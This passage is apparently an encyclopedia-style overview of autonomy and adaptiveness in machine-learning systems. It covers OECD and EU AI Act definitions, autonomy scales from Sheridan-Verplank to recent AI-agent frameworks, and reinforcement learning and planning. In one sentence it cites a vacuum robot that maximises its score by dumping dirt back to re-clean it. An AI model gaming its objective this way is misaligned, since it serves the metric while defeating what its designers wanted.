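# Partial autonomy and adaptation in machine-learning systems: how far AI can pursue complex goals without human direction

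## What does it mean for a machine to pursue a goal partly on its own?

A machine-learning system is partially autonomous when a person gives it a goal and it chooses some of the steps toward that goal without further human involvement. It is adaptive when its behaviour changes in response to new data or new conditions. These are different properties, though writers on AI tend to mention them together. A system can run unattended for years without changing its behaviour, or change daily while leaving every decision to its user. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean different things, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

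### Models, systems and objectives

A machine-learning system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes one kind of model, the neural network that recognises objects in pictures, as an algebraic expression made up of additions, multiplications and some nonlinear steps. The adjustable numbers in that expression are called weights. If *x* is the input, *w* the weights and *y* the output, then *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*). During training, a computer searches for values of *w* that give good outputs by running the function on data and adjusting the weights slightly to improve a score. Deployment is when people start to use the trained model, and in most systems *w* stays fixed from then on.

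The model is only one part of the system. Ordinary software around it fetches the input, passes on the output and sometimes stores records between uses, so the system can change while the model stays the same. Engineers mostly talk about models, but most legal definitions concern systems.

In learning from examples, people supply inputs with the right answers attached. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) illustrates this with a spam filter. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, training extracts the patterns that separate the two, and the filter then applies those patterns to unlabelled mail. In learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score rather than the right answer, and shifts toward actions that score well. A robot arm can learn to grasp things this way, by trial and error.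 Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, go through both kinds of training.

A system's objective is the result its computations work towards. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which draws on the organisation's 2024 memorandum explaining its definition of AI, lists several ways a system can have one. A developer can write the objective in directly, as a quantity to maximise. It can be implicit in a rule, such as stopping at red lights, whose purpose isn't written in the program. It can also be implicit in training data, in which case the engineers may not know what it is. Or the system can learn it gradually by interacting with people, as some recommender systems do.

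In the broadest usage, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use this definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, but concede that it would cover a pocket calculator and that calling a calculator an agent would not help anyone understand it. Most people now use the word more narrowly, for an AI system that takes actions in an environment, usually through software tools, to reach a goal. In a typical agent of this kind, the software around a language model runs a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts.

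### Three meanings of autonomy

The most common meaning is independence from the operator. The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system "can learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated the work to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers designed an agent to run without its user. A highly autonomous agent decides and acts alone, while a less autonomous one stops often for approval. Graded scales describe the levels in between.

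Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" to mean independence from the designer's prior knowledge. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. If someone moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times. Neither insect has an operator, so both are fully independent in the OECD's sense. But both depend entirely on assumptions that evolution built in, so *Intelligent Agents* does not count them as autonomous. An agent becomes autonomous by learning from what it perceives, as a robot vacuum cleaner does if it learns to predict where dirt will appear. Russell and Norvig do not require complete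 autonomy from the start, because an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random.

Much of what Russell and Norvig call autonomy is therefore what the OECD calls adaptiveness, and both usages are current. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers and observes that many of the writers take their idea of an agent's autonomy from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Anyone who applies a claim from those papers to a regulator's document risks assuming that a machine learns when it only runs unattended.

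Philosophers since Kant have used "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean choosing one's own ends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant held that an autonomous will gives the law to itself, and that a person who acts from inclination or habit is heteronomous, or ruled by something external to the will. A machine that pursues an assigned goal lacks this kind of autonomy, even if it works ingeniously and without supervision. Whether a machine could have it is open to dispute. One argument that it could not is that a rational agent would never revise its final goal, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved.

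Current definitions of AI, with one exception, do not require a system to choose its own goals. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain without outside intervention or oversight. It defines even an AI agent as only an "automated" entity. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, points out that this contradicts the definitions of acatech, the German engineering academy, and NIST, the US standards institute, which both assume that people set the goal beforehand.

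Where a machine's goals come from is also a separate question from who still has authority over it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it. An agent with goals fixed at its creation would then be autonomous if its maker had given up all control, while an agent that devises its own goals under a principal's mandate would not be. This is a minority usage, but it makes explicit an assumption that the word "autonomous" often carries, that nobody has the right to stop the agent. An agent can work without supervision while someone still has that right.

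### The OECD and EU definitions

The OECD's member countries revised their definition of an AI system in 2023. It covers machine-based systems that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", work out from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which can affect physical or virtual surroundings. According to the definition, AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

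The OECD's earlier definition of an AI system required "human-defined" objectives. The OECD dropped the phrase because a system can have objectives that nobody wrote into it. ChatGPT, for example, acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. According to the 2024 memorandum, one can always trace the setting of objectives back to a human who started the system's development, even when machines form sub-objectives or set objectives for other machines.

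The OECD added adaptiveness to its definition in 2023, with systems in mind such as speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. It says adaptiveness matters to regulators because a safety assurance given at deployment applies to the system as it then stands, and later adaptation may void it. A lasting assurance would have to hold for all future versions, whatever data they receive, which is far harder to give than an assurance about a system that doesn't change. The memorandum defines autonomy as the ability to "learn or act" without people, so its definition of autonomy overlaps slightly with adaptiveness.

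Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, closely follows the OECD text. It describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and adds that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use. The OECD had just dropped wording close to the first phrase because readers might take it to describe a single system whose autonomy goes up and down. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to read the article, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over its interpretation.

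The European Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition for a machine to count as an AI system, but only machines that people operate wholly by hand fail to meet it. Recital 12 of the Act requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". A program still meets this condition if a person must enter every input by hand, provided that nobody specifies the output exactly. The condition is weak because the Commission ties autonomy to inference. If a system works out its own output, no person has dictated that output, so the system is somewhat independent almost by definition. The autonomy condition therefore excludes few systems by itself. Most exclusions come from the inference requirement, which rules out software that only executes rules written by people, such as a database query for last month's customers.

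Adaptiveness is optional, a reading that depends entirely on the word "may". The Commission understands adaptiveness as self-learning during use, and its rough test is that the adapted system may give different results than before for the same inputs. A spam filter with frozen weights did all its learning before release, as did many other systems that the Act is plainly meant to cover. If the definition required learning in use, a provider could leave the Act's scope by switching the learning off. The guidelines are not quite consistent, though, because in another passage the Commission excludes some systems partly for their limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output", which looks like requiring adaptiveness after all.

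The guidelines also distinguish a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider means it for. A company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose may be to help one department with certain tasks. Fulfilling that purpose depends on factors outside the software, such as whether the documents are suitable, whether staff keep their questions within the right domain, and how the assistant fits into the wider workflow. A system can therefore meet its objective without fulfilling its purpose. *Intelligent Agents*, by Russell and Norvig, gives an example in which a designer who wants a clean floor scores a vacuum-cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it picks up. A perfectly rational robot may then maximize its score by repeatedly cleaning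 up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor.

### AI agents and agentic AI

"AI agent" and "agentic AI" are newer terms that many people use as synonyms. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, distinguishes them. According to the definitions in a companion OECD article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed for specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that split up a task and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable environments and with minimal supervision. For example, a single program that repairs software is an AI agent, while a team of such programs, with one assigning work to the others, is agentic AI.

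The working paper compared existing definitions. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, all 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and autonomy is prevalent too. Adaptiveness and influence on the environment appear often but not always. Technical writers thus roughly agree with the lawyers that autonomy is close to essential and adaptiveness is common. However, "adapts" has a weaker meaning in the OECD's phrase about agents than in the EU's guidelines. An agent that responds sensibly to a changed context fits the OECD's phrase, while the EU's guidelines require self-learning.

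These definitions are not settled. Singapore's government framework for agentic AI, which Raji and Bashir quote, requires multi-step planning with AI agents but does not require more than one, and it states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". The French computing institute Inria (2026) finds no broadly accepted definition of agentic AI in either law or engineering. Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven regulatory and industry texts and objects that legal definitions confuse what a model can do with the architecture around it, and treat autonomy as a single quantity. The objection has some merit, because the OECD's account of agentic AI combines the number of agents, the length of the work, the unpredictability of the surroundings and how little supervision there is, and these need not go together. For example, one agent can work alone for days, while a team of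 twenty can stop for human approval at every step.

### Automation, capability and agency

Automation means that a process runs without human intervention under specified conditions, as with fire alarms and airbags. According to bidt, autonomy begins where a task is too complex for anyone to program the right behaviour for each situation in advance, so developers cannot always predict what the system will do. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarises a different view from the researcher Kaber, who denies that autonomy is simply a higher grade of automation. Kaber judges it by how little a system depends on its environment, the people around it and fixed procedures. A factory robot that works flawlessly among parts laid out to the millimetre depends heavily on its environment.

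Capability is how well a system performs, usually on standard tests. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run alone on simple, well-defined jobs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, similarly distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do from what it has permission to do alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests, which cannot measure how much user involvement an agent needs.

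Agency is the hardest of these words to define. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an intention is just an impetus to act, and they connect it to an agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it does sums in the background unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but regularly asks for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. According to PPC Land, the OECD's working paper uses a more demanding definition, which ties agency to independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation. This is somewhat closer to what philosophers mean by autonomy. Under either definition, a thermostat has almost no agency, however long it runs by itself.

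### Four machines

The table places four familiar machines by their independence from the operator and by how far their behaviour changes in use.

| | Little adaptiveness | Much adaptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | Fixed spam filter that labels mail and leaves the user to delete it | Recommender that learns a user's taste and leaves the user to choose |
| **Much autonomy** | Thermostat; coding agent with fixed weights, if one looks only at the model | The same coding agent, if one counts its memory |

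A thermostat has plenty of autonomy, since once somebody sets the temperature it switches the heating on and off for months with no human involvement. But its goal is simple, with one quantity to monitor and one switch to operate. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of how impressive a machine is. A coding agent differs from a thermostat mostly in the number of steps, choices and surprises between the goal and its achievement. Under the AI Act, an ordinary thermostat would presumably not be an AI system, because it only executes a rule that people wrote.

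The spam filter learned from examples before release and has not changed since. It still counts as AI in the EU, which does not require adaptiveness. Its row in the table depends on a product decision. If the provider lets it delete messages unseen, it moves down to the thermostat's row even though its weights and accuracy stay the same, which is Feng and colleagues' point about design. The recommender is the reverse of the thermostat. It updates its model of the user with every skipped song, but the user still presses play. By Russell and Norvig's standard, the recommender is more autonomous than the thermostat because it relies on its own observations, while the thermostat relies on its designer.

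The coding agent is the difficult case. When a programmer asks it to fix a fault, it reads files, edits them, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. Its weights *w* do not change as it works. Its output is *y* = *f*(*r*, *c*; *w*), where *r* is the programmer's request and *c* is the context, everything the software has placed before the model so far: the files, the error messages, the agent's earlier attempts and often notes saved from previous sessions. Given the same *r* and *c*, the agent behaves the same way each time, apart from deliberate randomness in how the model picks its words. But the same request may produce quite different behaviour later, because *c* has grown. The Commission's test of different results for the same inputs therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether the context counts as part of the input.

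A strict reader will object that nothing has adapted, because the function has not changed, and that the loose reading admits too much. Many thermostats, for example, switch on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so what they do at 20 depends on what happened before, yet hardly anybody would call that self-learning. The reply is that the AI Act defines a system, not a model, and a file of notes that the agent writes and later rereads is part of the system. Inria counts memory among the characteristic features of agentic AI. The OECD's worry about lapsed assurances also applies here, since it concerns changes in behaviour, wherever the change is stored.

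It is probably better to say that an agent has adapted only when it stores something that changes how it works in later sessions. An agent that changes course after a failed test is responding to its input, much as a chess program responds to a move, although Russell and Norvig would rightly rank it above the wasp. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next, and works differently because of them, has adapted as a system even though its model hasn't changed since release. Tests run on release day, when the notes were empty, therefore covered a different system from the one the programmer is using three months later.

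## How are degrees of autonomy told apart?

A programmer who uses a coding agent needs to know how much of the job it will do without asking. Engineers have graded machines on this since the 1970s, starting with undersea robots, then cars and now AI agents. The scales all run from a person in full control to a machine acting on its own, but they measure different things. Some measure who makes the decision, others who takes over after a failure, and others how much the machine could affect, but none of them measures adaptation.

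### Ten levels and four functions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely. Engineers remember the report mostly for its list of ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the simpler version of that list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

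| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
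| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Some levels differ in how much power the person has over a decision, and others in how much the person learns about it. From levels 2 to 4, the computer increasingly narrows the person's choice. At level 5 the computer does nothing until the person answers, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From levels 7 to 9 the computer acts alone, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

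Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out that the list mainly concerns deciding. They divided automation into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and graded each one separately from low to high. A storm-warning system may gather and analyse all the data but leave officials to decide on an evacuation and carry it out. A washing machine is roughly the reverse, since it acts automatically and does little else. No single level describes both machines well. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. That choice matters because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For example, an official who no longer looks at the raw measurements may find it harder to notice that the analysis is wrong.

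Sheridan came to think that people took the ten levels too seriously, according to a remark from 2000 that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes in a 2020 text hosted by the STS Roundtable. Shneiderman objects that a one-dimensional scale only represents cases where more automation means less human control. A phone camera does not fit this pattern, because it sets the focus and exposure by itself while the photographer still controls the picture. Shneiderman is not fully satisfied with grading the four functions separately, because he thinks it still implies that designers should aim for full automation.

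### Who takes over when a car fails

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE, an association of automotive engineers, sets it out in the standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. The scale's six levels depend on who performs the driving task and who handles the fallback, the response needed when the system fails or can't continue.

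At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system also handles the fallback, for example by pulling over. At Level 5 the system does all of this under any conditions.

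Those conditions make up the operational domain, which might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The level does not depend on how demanding the domain is. A shuttle that circles a private campus at walking pace can be Level 4, while a car that drives itself through heavy motorway traffic is Level 3 if someone must be ready to take the wheel.

SAE applies the levels to whichever feature is engaged at the time, so one car can operate at Level 1 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. The levels describe the roles the designers intended, regardless of how people behave, so someone who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

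The 2021 edition is still current. According to the engineering site GlobalSpec, it clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and the role of the person on standby. The international version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review, and work began in August 2023 on a successor that ISO and SAE will publish jointly.

### Levels and impact for AI agents

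Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the driving levels to AI agents in general. At A.0, a system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it automates one task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, though the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. An A.3 system does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight or control.

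The levels do not match those for cars exactly. A person at SAE's Level 3 is a backup for when the system can't cope, while a principal at A.3 takes part in the important decisions even when everything is going well.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure an agent's causal impact separately, under the name "efficacy". They grade the agent's control over its surroundings as constrained, intermediate or comprehensive, and the surroundings themselves as simulated, mediated or physical. If *c* is the degree of control and *s* the kind of surroundings, each numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, their matrix amounts to

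*E* = *c* + *s* − 1.

An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Constrained control over physical objects (1 + 3 − 1) and comprehensive control over a simulation (3 + 1 − 1) both score E.3. The scores are meant as rough guides, and the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

To measure control more exactly, they suggest "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how far an agent's actions can determine what its sensors later pick up. It runs from 0 to 1. Control is constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to just under 0.67, and comprehensive at 0.67 or above. An agent with near-total command of a video game would score close to 1, so the second factor is needed to reflect how much the surroundings matter.

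The matrix has a gap between mediated and physical surroundings. In mediated surroundings, an agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it, while physical surroundings consist of tangible objects. A program that deletes a customer database fits neither description, and neither does a financial agent that executes trades worth millions, which is one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples of high impact.

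They also score goal complexity and generality (the breadth of an agent's abilities), and combine all four scores into a profile. Their examples are AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| Score | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
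|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

The two language models are several generations old, but the comparison is still useful. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, though AlphaGo can affect nothing except a game of Go. A single number that combined autonomy with impact would hide this. The profiles also depend on the setup, because adding tools can raise a model's scores without changing the model itself.

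Some of the scores are debatable. AlphaGo chooses every move itself, but it gets only A.3 because people start and end the games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. Waymo gets A.4 even though people monitor its cars remotely and sometimes help them in unusual situations. It isn't obvious why the human support AlphaGo gets should count against it more than Waymo's does.

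### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by what its user has to do. They illustrate their five levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level.

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
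- **Collaborator (L2).** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It stops only when it can't get past an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs permission for a consequential action.
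- **Observer (L5).** The agent works through to a finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but can't influence it in any other way.

The difference between neighbouring levels can be small. Before writing the final report, an L3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation.

The example supports their claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since the same agent could operate at any of the five levels. The separation holds less well for weak agents, though, because asking fewer questions will not help them finish a difficult task, whereas a developer can always make a capable agent ask more.

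Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy in which an agent's level depends partly on its capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a threshold *T*, the agent counts as L5. If it doesn't, the evaluator adds the help an approver would give, then a consultant's, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is the highest *l* for which *s*(*l*) ≥ *T*, where *s*(*l*) is its success rate with the help that belongs to level *l*. The agent's design affects the result, because an agent that always waits for approval will fail the first round. But a stronger model can also raise *s*(5) above the threshold, which moves the agent up to L5 even though nobody has changed how it interacts with its user. The result also depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks and *T*.

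### Scoring an agent from its code

Testing an agent by running it costs money and can do damage. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead read the orchestration code, the ordinary software that passes a model's output to tools and other agents. Using AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, they scored five attributes as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy.

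Two of the attributes, actions and environment, concern impact. The score for actions ranges from conversation only, through using a fixed set of tools, to running any code the model writes. For environment, agents that run inside a Docker container get the middle score. The container is a sealed-off software environment that prevents them from directly altering the machine they run on, but by default these agents can still reach the internet.

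The other three attributes concern oversight. Orchestration covers whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, only limited the number of steps, or did neither. The human-in-the-loop score often comes from one AutoGen setting, which determines whether an agent consults the user always, only about when to stop, or never. Observability depends on whether the system gives users dashboards or explanations, keeps only logs, or keeps no records.

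Three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications built with the AutoGen framework. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user by default. All ten kept some kind of record. Most applications kept AutoGen's default settings, so a framework's developers have a lot of influence over how autonomous the agents built with it are. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps code inside a container.

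To check whether the scoring was consistent, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The overall value was 0.64, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. Agreement was slightly higher for orchestration (0.67) and human-in-the-loop (0.65), and lower for environment (0.60), observability (0.47) and actions (0.30). The low value for actions is a problem for the method, because what an agent can do is central to its risk. Developers often add their own tools or use a second framework, which makes it hard to tell from the code what actions are available.

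Feng and colleagues object that code inspection also misses much of what happens between an agent and its user. Cihon and colleagues found that in two of their ten applications, one agent consults a person while several others work without any human input. They also could not say whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. The answer may depend on which actions need approval.

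### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault that prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent works inside a container for at most fifty rounds, reading whatever files it chooses, editing them and running tests. It keeps a log but asks the programmer nothing while it works. If it succeeds, it shows her the change and adds it to the live product only if she approves. If it fails, the surrounding software deletes the container, and the live product stays as it was.

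The table shows this agent's approximate grade on each scale, and how the grade would change if the developer altered one thing. In the third column, the agent updates the live product itself and tells the programmer afterwards. In the fourth, it still needs her approval but works directly on her computer instead of in a container. SAE wrote its levels for cars, so that row is only an analogy.

| Scale | Agent as described | No approval needed | No container |
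|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for the edits, 5 for the update | Update rises to 7 | No change |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on all four functions, except for the decision to update | Deciding becomes high throughout | No change |
| SAE | Level 4, since the software handles failure | No change | Level 3, if she must step in after a failure |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.3 | A.4 | No change |
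| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.3 | Probably higher | Probably higher |
| Feng and colleagues | L4, approver | L5, observer | No change |
| Cihon and colleagues | Actions higher, the other four middle | Human-in-the-loop becomes higher | Environment becomes higher |

Without the approval step, the agent reaches the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, because the programmer can only watch it or switch it off. It is one level below the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale and three below the top of Sheridan and Verplank's, whose highest levels require the computer to withhold information from people. Someone who reads that an agent has "the highest level of autonomy" therefore needs to know which scale the writer used.

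The frameworks disagree more sharply if the container is removed. The agent then scores higher under code inspection, because it can affect more. Its autonomy falls under the SAE analogy, because the programmer may have to clean up her computer if the agent fails halfway through the job. Feng and colleagues would leave the level unchanged, since her role while the agent works is the same. The underlying question is whether autonomy includes an agent's reach. Cihon and colleagues include it, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it separately. Scoring it separately seems better, because reach and independence call for different precautions. A container limits the damage an agent can do even if it rarely asks for permission, and an approval step gives the programmer a chance to catch mistakes however much the agent can reach.

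Giving the agent a file of notes that it rereads in later sessions would not change any grade in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would count this kind of memory towards goal complexity because it helps an agent pursue goals over longer periods.

### Is autonomy a single quantity?

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy has at least two dimensions. They distinguished self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A planetary rover that keeps itself powered and upright for months but drives only where its controllers send it is very self-sufficient but not very self-directed. A toddler is self-directed but not very self-sufficient. They also argued that no machine or person is competent in every task and situation, so a level of autonomy assigned to a whole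 machine means little without a list of the tasks and situations it covers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego object that levels of autonomy present a difference in kind as a difference of degree. A chatbot runs its model and returns the text, while an agent's software runs the model in a loop and carries out its output as commands. On this view, a developer turns a chatbot into an agent by adding that loop and connecting the model to tools, not by gradually removing people. Regulators who look only at the amount of human involvement may then overlook the tool permissions and access controls that determine what the agent can do.

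The loop is an important threshold, and scales that run from a chatbot to an unsupervised agent tend to obscure it, but systems that have the loop still vary a lot in autonomy. Osmond and Jego describe autonomy as the absence of a step where a human confirms the model's output before a command is executed. A developer can put that step before every command, before risky ones or before none, which amounts to a scale. Osmond and Jego even use numbered levels in the same paper, when they complain that some regulators' definitions leave out "Level 3" agents. The architecture also comes in degrees. Cihon and colleagues list a scale from the software company LangChain that grades how much of a program's course the model determines, from none, through choosing a single action, to a loop with unlimited actions.

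Scoring each function separately answers part of the objection from Bradshaw and colleagues. In the invoice example, separate scores show that the programmer controls only one decision, which a single level would not show. The scores still depend on the task, however. An agent may analyse a small program well and a large one badly, so someone still has to specify which of them the score covers.

Separate scores also can't always be ranked. One agent is clearly more autonomous than another only if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. Two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues scored can't be ranked this way. GPT-Academic gets the higher-autonomy score for actions, environment and orchestration, but it always consults its user. AutoTx gets middle scores on those three but never consults its user, and the two are equal on observability. A security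 team worried about what an agent could break would probably restrict GPT-Academic first, while a manager worried about unreviewed decisions would start with AutoTx.

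## How does a learned system turn a broad goal into actions?

A programmer who asks an agent to fix the date on the invoices specifies the result but not the steps. In older planning systems, people wrote down in advance how to break each task into steps. Current agents work out most of the steps themselves, using ways of working they learned in training.

### What makes a goal complex

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare pursuing a goal to finding a way through a maze. The maze gets harder as the route gets longer, each junction offers more turnings, and more things have to happen in parallel. Many goals also break up into subgoals, which may have to be achieved in a particular order, and some goals change during the work. Competing aims add to the difficulty. For example, a search drone has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

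On their scale, GC.0 means having no goal. A GC.1 agent pursues a single goal fairly directly, and a GC.2 agent needs a more complex sequence of actions to reach it. A GC.3 agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 agent must balance and order many subgoals, which may themselves be hard. A GC.5 agent can also interpret underspecified objectives and generate new goals without limit. It seems odd to put these two abilities at the same level, since language-model agents routinely interpret vague requests but are far from being able to generate new goals without limit.

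Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the length of the plan as a rough measure of a goal's complexity, perhaps compared with the time a person would need. This is practical, but it captures only one part of complexity and leaves out the number of options at each step. Renaming a thousand files takes a thousand steps but hardly any decisions, while a medical diagnosis may take three steps with dozens of possibilities at each.

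Fixing the invoice fault is a modest goal that may take a few dozen steps. The cause could lie in the page template, the database or the server's clock, so the agent soon has several possible paths to choose from. The order of steps also matters, because an agent that hasn't reproduced the fault can't tell whether its repair worked. If the repair breaks something else, fixing that becomes a new subgoal.

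### Why late rewards make learning hard

Reinforcement learning describes this kind of problem mathematically. At time *t* the agent observes a state *s*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. It then receives a reward *r*ₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define the value of a state as the expected discounted return from there onwards:

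*V*^π(*s*) = E[*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …]

E is the average over the possible random outcomes, and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning means finding a policy with a high value. In the invoice job, the state would include the program's files and everything the agent has seen so far. An action would be a command or an edit. The reward might be 1 if the repaired program passes its tests, and 0 at every earlier step.

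A single reward at the end of a task gives an agent little to learn from. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward on the fiftieth step counts for 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, at the start, so good and bad opening moves have almost the same value. Setting γ close to 1 fixes this, but an untrained agent may still never reach the reward. With four possible actions at each of twenty steps, and only one sequence that works, about one random attempt in a trillion succeeds. Even when the agent reaches the reward, a single number for the whole attempt doesn't show which of the fifty actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A survey, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), connects it to the small size of the actions, since smaller actions mean a deeper search and more steps between the decision that mattered and the reward.

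### Planning in larger steps

One remedy is to plan in larger steps and fill in the details later. Planners have done this since 1975 with hierarchical task networks. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) explains them with a delivery problem. The planner starts with a compound task, such as getting a box to another city. A "method" replaces the compound task with smaller tasks and constraints on them, such as their order. The planner repeats this until only primitive tasks remain, which the system can carry out directly. In the delivery problem, these are loading the truck, driving to the plane, unloading the truck, loading the plane, flying, and unloading the plane. Each primitive task has preconditions and effects. For example, loading the truck requires the box and the truck to be in the same place, and afterwards the box is in the truck.

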